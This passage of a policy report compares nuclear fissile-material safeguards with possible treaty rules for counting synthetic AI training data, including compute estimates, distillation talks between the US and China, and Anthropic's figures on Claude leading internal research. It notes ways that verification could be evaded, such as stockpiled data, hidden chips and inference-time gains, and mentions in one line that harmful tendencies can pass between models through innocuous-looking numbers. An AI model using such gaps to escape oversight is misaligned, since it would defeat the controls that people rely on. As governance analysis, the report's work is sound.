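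Other American measures are milder. In his April memo, Kratsios promises to share information with AI companies, but The Next Web notes that the memo isn't binding, and Lawfare doubted that it would worry Chinese developers. American companies have been slow to warn each other about suspicious accounts because they are unsure what competition law allows. A bill from October, the *AI Cyber Defense Act*, would have the US standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The definition may be more useful than the standards, since the agency would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing of open models.

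None of these measures would bind China, so the nearest thing to a nuclear supply agreement would have to come from talks between Washington and Beijing. American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard but said it was open to acting against actual theft. It made no concrete commitments. The two governments have not agreed on what would count as theft, and Reuters reported in November that distillation was still legal.

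## The arguments for calling it use, production, or something between

Private terms of service now govern who may train on a model's outputs and when. A treaty that limited AI training would have to settle the same question. It could classify the inference that generates those outputs as use or as production, or it could record the data first and control it later. No draft treaty sets out all three options, so the wording of the rules below is hypothetical. The arguments about them are this report's own, based on the nuclear and technical facts, except where a source is named.

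### What scholars make of nuclear comparisons

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, on subjects from the first attempts to control atomic energy to safety rules for power stations. These writers tend to acknowledge the same differences: software is intangible and hard to monitor, AI changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and nothing has produced a shared sense of danger like the one after Hiroshima.

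Hatz defends the comparison anyway, because much of its value doesn't depend on similarity. Nuclear strategy offers concepts such as deterrence, and failed nuclear plans offer warnings. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one account because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. It is also useful to learn why a nuclear rule would not work for AI. This defence is persuasive, but it means a comparison can be worth making without being evidence for any particular rule. Hatz describes no work that compares reactor plutonium with training data, so this comparison has no established literature behind it.

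The nearest published comparison is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where Sastry, Heim and colleagues liken training a model to enriching uranium. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the material inside. They find the comparison encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades. But they warn that border guards can't detect chips by their radiation, and that there is no nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's parameters, which lets anyone with moderate expertise run the model without paying to train it.

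Enriched uranium resembles synthetic data in a way that plutonium does not, because it retains the benefit of earlier work. Enriching uranium for a power reactor takes well over half the work needed to make it bomb-grade. Similarly, text from a strong model passes some of the benefit of that model's training to the next model trained on it. The resemblance goes no further, because uranium can't be copied the way text can.

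AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that AI becomes valuable by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. It describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel and prefers standards bodies such as the one for civil aviation. This is a strong case against trying to keep training data from other countries, since text is even harder to withhold than chips, but a weaker one against counting and inspection, which the IAEA applies to countries that already have nuclear material.

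### If generating data is use

The first rule might read:

> Parties shall limit computation that changes a model's parameters. They may run existing models for any purpose, including to generate training data.

The rule's main attraction is that ordinary services could continue without reporting how they use AI. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, for example, would not have to tell an inspector what it asked or which answers it kept. The rule resembles the narrow definition in the drafts of a fissile material cut-off treaty, under which plutonium counts as produced only when someone separates it. It is also close to the definition of a training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

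Leaving out an activity that is hard to verify can make a treaty possible. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests did not ban underground tests, which were difficult to detect. Nobody can yet verify what a developer does with stored text, so the same reasoning supports leaving the generation of that text out of an AI treaty.

However, a state could obey this rule and still build up a stockpile of data. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, whose developer generates 15 trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth. Suppose the developer has 10,000 H100 chips, which reach 10% of their peak speed when generating text and 40% when training:

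$$\text{generation} = \frac{1.2 \times 10^{25}}{10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.1} = 1.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 139\ \text{days}$$

$$\text{training} = \frac{3.6 \times 10^{24}}{10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 9 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 10\ \text{days}$$

A state that began generating the text only after leaving the treaty would need about five months, while one that had already generated it legally would need ten days. Other governments would then have about ten days to respond, which is roughly how long the IAEA expects a state to take to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts.

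Defenders of the rule could reply that the state still needs 10,000 chips, so a treaty can gain time by limiting chips instead of data. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its executive council cap annual chip production for this reason. With 1,000 chips, training would take over three months. That delay would help, but it would affect only the last step, because the state could take its time generating the data beforehand. Stockpiled data also goes out of date when newer models write better text, but it would keep its value for longer under a treaty that stopped the development of better models.

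### If generating data is production

A stricter rule might read:

> Computation used to generate data that could train a model counts towards the developer's limit from the first token, whether or not anyone trains on the data.

The limit would have to apply to developers, because nobody knows in advance which models will be trained on a text. Unlike the European method, it would count the compute used to generate a dataset only once, however many models were trained on it.

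The best argument for the production rule is that it covers data generation, which may account for most of the computation. Scher and Thiergart warn that parameter updates could become a small fraction of training computation, with most of it going to generating high-quality synthetic data. In the example above, generation already accounts for 77% of the computation, which a limit on parameter updates alone would leave unregulated. The production rule would also treat stored text and reinforcement-learning rollouts alike, so a developer could not escape the limit by saving its data first and training later.

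The trouble is that almost any text could train a model. Suppose the annual limit is $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a chatbot with 100 billion parameters has 100 million users who each ask five questions a day. At 1,000 tokens an answer, it writes 500 billion tokens daily, which takes

$$(2 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{11}) = 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The service would have to close after ten days. To keep it open all year, the treaty would have to allow about $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer that used a tenth of this allowance for training data could generate 18 trillion tokens, nearly twice Forethought's round figure for the training data of a GPT-4-class model. Any limit high enough to keep popular services open would therefore also allow stockpiling.

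One remedy is to exempt answers that a company delivers to customers and then deletes. Inspectors can check the delivery but not the deletion, so they would largely have to trust the company. A firmer remedy is to separate companies that serve customers from companies that train models. Companies that did no training, and passed no outputs to anyone who did, could serve customers without limit, while companies that trained models would have to count everything they generated. Auditors could at least check which companies owned or paid each other. But the leading developers would have to split in two, and Cursor could no longer improve its coding model every few hours from its users' reactions.

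The nuclear precedent supports the production rule less than the word "production" suggests. Safeguards accounts record "nuclear production", but the entry doesn't count against any quota. An equivalent of the production rule would cap the plutonium that power stations make, and therefore the electricity they generate from uranium. The NPT contains no such cap, and few countries with reactors would have signed it if it did.

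### If the treaty records first and controls later

The intermediate rule might read:

> Developers shall record the model-generated data that they keep from their own models. Nobody may use more than an agreed amount of computation to train on such data without permission, and every application for permission shall include the record.

This follows nuclear practice most closely, with training in place of reprocessing. The authorities would decide once the data's purpose is clear, because a company that loads an answer into a training run intends to train on it.

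The draft by Scher and colleagues already sets out much of the inspection process. Inspectors would have supervised access to the training data for larger runs, with a log of what they looked at and safeguards against copying. During the run, the technical body could ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. The draft doesn't require developers to disclose where the data came from, but a further clause could require them to state which model wrote each part, how much that model wrote in total, how they selected from it, and how much computation it all took. Inspectors would use these details to estimate the data's value, much as they use a fuel assembly's burnup to estimate the value of its plutonium before anyone separates it.

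Developers already hold years of model outputs without records of which model produced them. Exempting this old data from the treaty would favour the companies with the largest archives, much as Pakistan complains that a ban on new fissile material would favour India. Banning all undocumented text would be too harsh, since it would exclude most of the internet. A treaty could instead presume that undocumented model outputs came from the best model the developer could access at the time, unless the developer showed otherwise. This would give honest developers a reason to reconstruct their records, although dishonest ones could still pass off model outputs as human writing.

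The intermediate rule also needs a checkpoint as distinct as a reprocessing plant, which is a large, heavily shielded building used for little else. Few countries have one. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model within a day, so the checkpoint for data is an event rather than a place. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from a 1987 missile treaty that future verification will depend on making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart.

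Some developers also train too often for inspectors to approve each round separately. If Cursor starts a new round every five hours, it would need almost 1,800 approvals a year. Inspectors could instead approve the procedure once, with limits on the data it may use and the total computation. This would not go far beyond the draft, which already allows the technical body to approve small changes to a run in advance.

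A model that learnt continuously would be harder to fit into the rule. According to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, today's language models are mostly static, because a model that learns new tasks often gets worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a model might update its parameters during every conversation. Data would then enter training as soon as the model or its user wrote it, and inspectors would have no time to intervene first. They would have to license the whole service or leave it alone, so the rule would become one of the other two.

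### Quantity, copying and improvement

A significant quantity is a useful measure for plutonium because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. No number of tokens marks a similar threshold, as one would expect if AI Frontiers is right that AI becomes valuable gradually. Data also varies enormously in quality. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have. Such gains are probably limited to narrow tasks, but they still make a general token limit meaningless.

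Drafters could still choose a threshold. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as Scher and colleagues note, and the IAEA's 8 kg is itself a disputed planning figure. An arbitrary threshold does the least harm where it only triggers paperwork, so a rough minimum for reporting data could be good enough for the intermediate rule. The production rule uses its threshold to ration inference, so a bad choice would either close services or fail to restrain anyone.

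The value of data depends on the model that wrote it and on how the developer selected it. Plutonium also varies in quality with its history, but a laboratory can measure its isotopes from a sample, whereas inspectors can't measure the quality of a text that way. Harmful tendencies can even pass between models through lists of numbers that look harmless. The production rule would count a valuable proof and a page of nonsense equally if they took the same computation to write, and the use rule would not take quality into account at all. Only a record of the text's origin addresses these differences in quality, and inspectors would have to re-run samples to verify it.

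Copying favours the production rule, because a model generates a text only once, no matter how many times it is copied. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating chips partly because many people can use the same data at once without using it up. The intermediate rule would have to attach the record to the text rather than to its location, so that anyone who wanted to train on a copy would need the original record. This could work among countries in the treaty. If a copy reached a country outside it, the record could not prevent training there, but other governments could still use it to see what that country might have.

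Improvement from one generation to the next may matter most. Plutonium from one reactor, even a breeder, can fuel another reactor but doesn't make it any better at producing plutonium. But a model trained on good synthetic data can produce better data for its successor. Suppose each round reduces the computation needed for a given ability by 20%. After ten rounds, the developer needs 11% of the original amount ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), and a limit on computation that once ruled out a dangerous model no longer does.

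Forethought thinks such rounds, if they work for language models, could follow each other much faster than pre-training runs. It also warns that a developer could go through many rounds without releasing a model, leaving outsiders unsure how far it had got. The use rule would limit each round, but not the number of rounds. The production rule would limit total computation, but each FLOP would achieve more as the models improved. The intermediate rule would let the authorities see how many generations of models had led to a dataset and refuse the next one. This seems the best reason to prefer the intermediate rule, provided that each record lists the model that wrote the text and that model's ancestors.

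### Whether the parameter update can serve as the barrier

Text has no radiation barrier, but a person who steals a trillion tokens still has to train a model on them, which takes many chips if the model is large. The need for training could therefore provide some of the protection against misuse that radiation and the need for reprocessing provide for plutonium in spent fuel.

The barrier is real for large new models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years to reach the ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP, assuming a fast, low-precision number format. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on such a cluster would take about 18 years at the slower speed assumed above, even if the developer already had all the data.

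The barrier is much lower for someone who wants to improve an existing model. Suppose a dataset has 800,000 examples, like DeepSeek's, with an average of 5,000 tokens each. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on it once takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Sixteen H100s could do this in about three days, and the draft treaty would not require permission or monitoring. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a reprocessing plant small enough to fit in a garage.

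The barrier also gets lower over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation needed falls by nine-tenths in a little over two years. The radiation from caesium-137 in spent fuel takes about a century to fall that much. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would, at that rate, need only 16 after about six years.

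Inspectors would probably lose track of the training long before that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands to millions of leading AI chips have no publicly known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still monitor chips inside declared facilities, however far the threshold fell. Checking for parameter updates would then still be useful for known chips, but would do little to prevent training on hidden ones.

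A developer may be able to improve a model's results without updating its parameters. Goemans and colleagues describe a four-billion-parameter Alibaba model that matched larger reasoning models when it used a new method of combining many attempts at an answer. A model can also look up stored solutions while it works. Synthetic data would then improve the results without entering a training run, and under all the rules considered here the improvement would count only as ordinary inference. Nuclear controls have no similar gap, because plutonium in spent fuel is useless for a bomb until someone separates it.

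### When AI does the research

The hardest objection to counting data generation because it helps to make the next model is that inference can also write the training code, design the experiments and interpret the results. If a treaty counts generating practice problems for a model, its drafters need a reason not to count writing the code that trains on them.

AI already does some of the research used to develop AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The share had been below 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude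 can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own, but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The estimate is rough. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to assess that product's contribution. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside view in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it was open to more than one interpretation. The rise since February is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading, but the 26%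 figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

Counting FLOP would be a poor way to regulate this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development computation in one week of July. A regulator could add that to a total, but the total would barely reflect the research's effect. Suppose a model with $10^{12}$ parameters writes a million tokens of code and notes, and finds a way to save a tenth of the computation in a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run. Leaving aside the experiments, the writing takes $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and the discovery saves $10^{24}$, or 500,000 times as much.

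The European Commission limits what counts by letting developers leave out failed experiments in data generation if they discard the results, even though their engineers keep whatever they learnt. In effect, this exempts lessons learnt by humans, which is sensible because nobody can express an engineer's experience in FLOP. The exemption is harder to apply when an AI model reads the failed results and plans the next experiment. The lesson then passes through stored text, and it isn't clear that a developer has discarded results if it has given them to its AI researcher.

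A treaty could count only text that a training run learns from directly, which would include practice problems but exclude training code and research notes. This distinction is clear enough for inspectors to apply, and it suits the intermediate rule, which already places its control where data enters training. It would be much harder to defend under the production rule, which is based on counting the inference that goes into the next model, because the code may well contribute more to that model than the data does.

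The use rule's exemption for inference may have become too broad. Scher and colleagues exempted inference partly because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially. They also wrote that checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. If models now lead a quarter of the research at a leading developer, the exemption covers far more than it did when they drafted it.

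The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research through separate prohibitions instead of a compute limit. To enforce them, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. As AI models take over the work, a forbidden project would need fewer of those people, and inspectors would have fewer witnesses to question.
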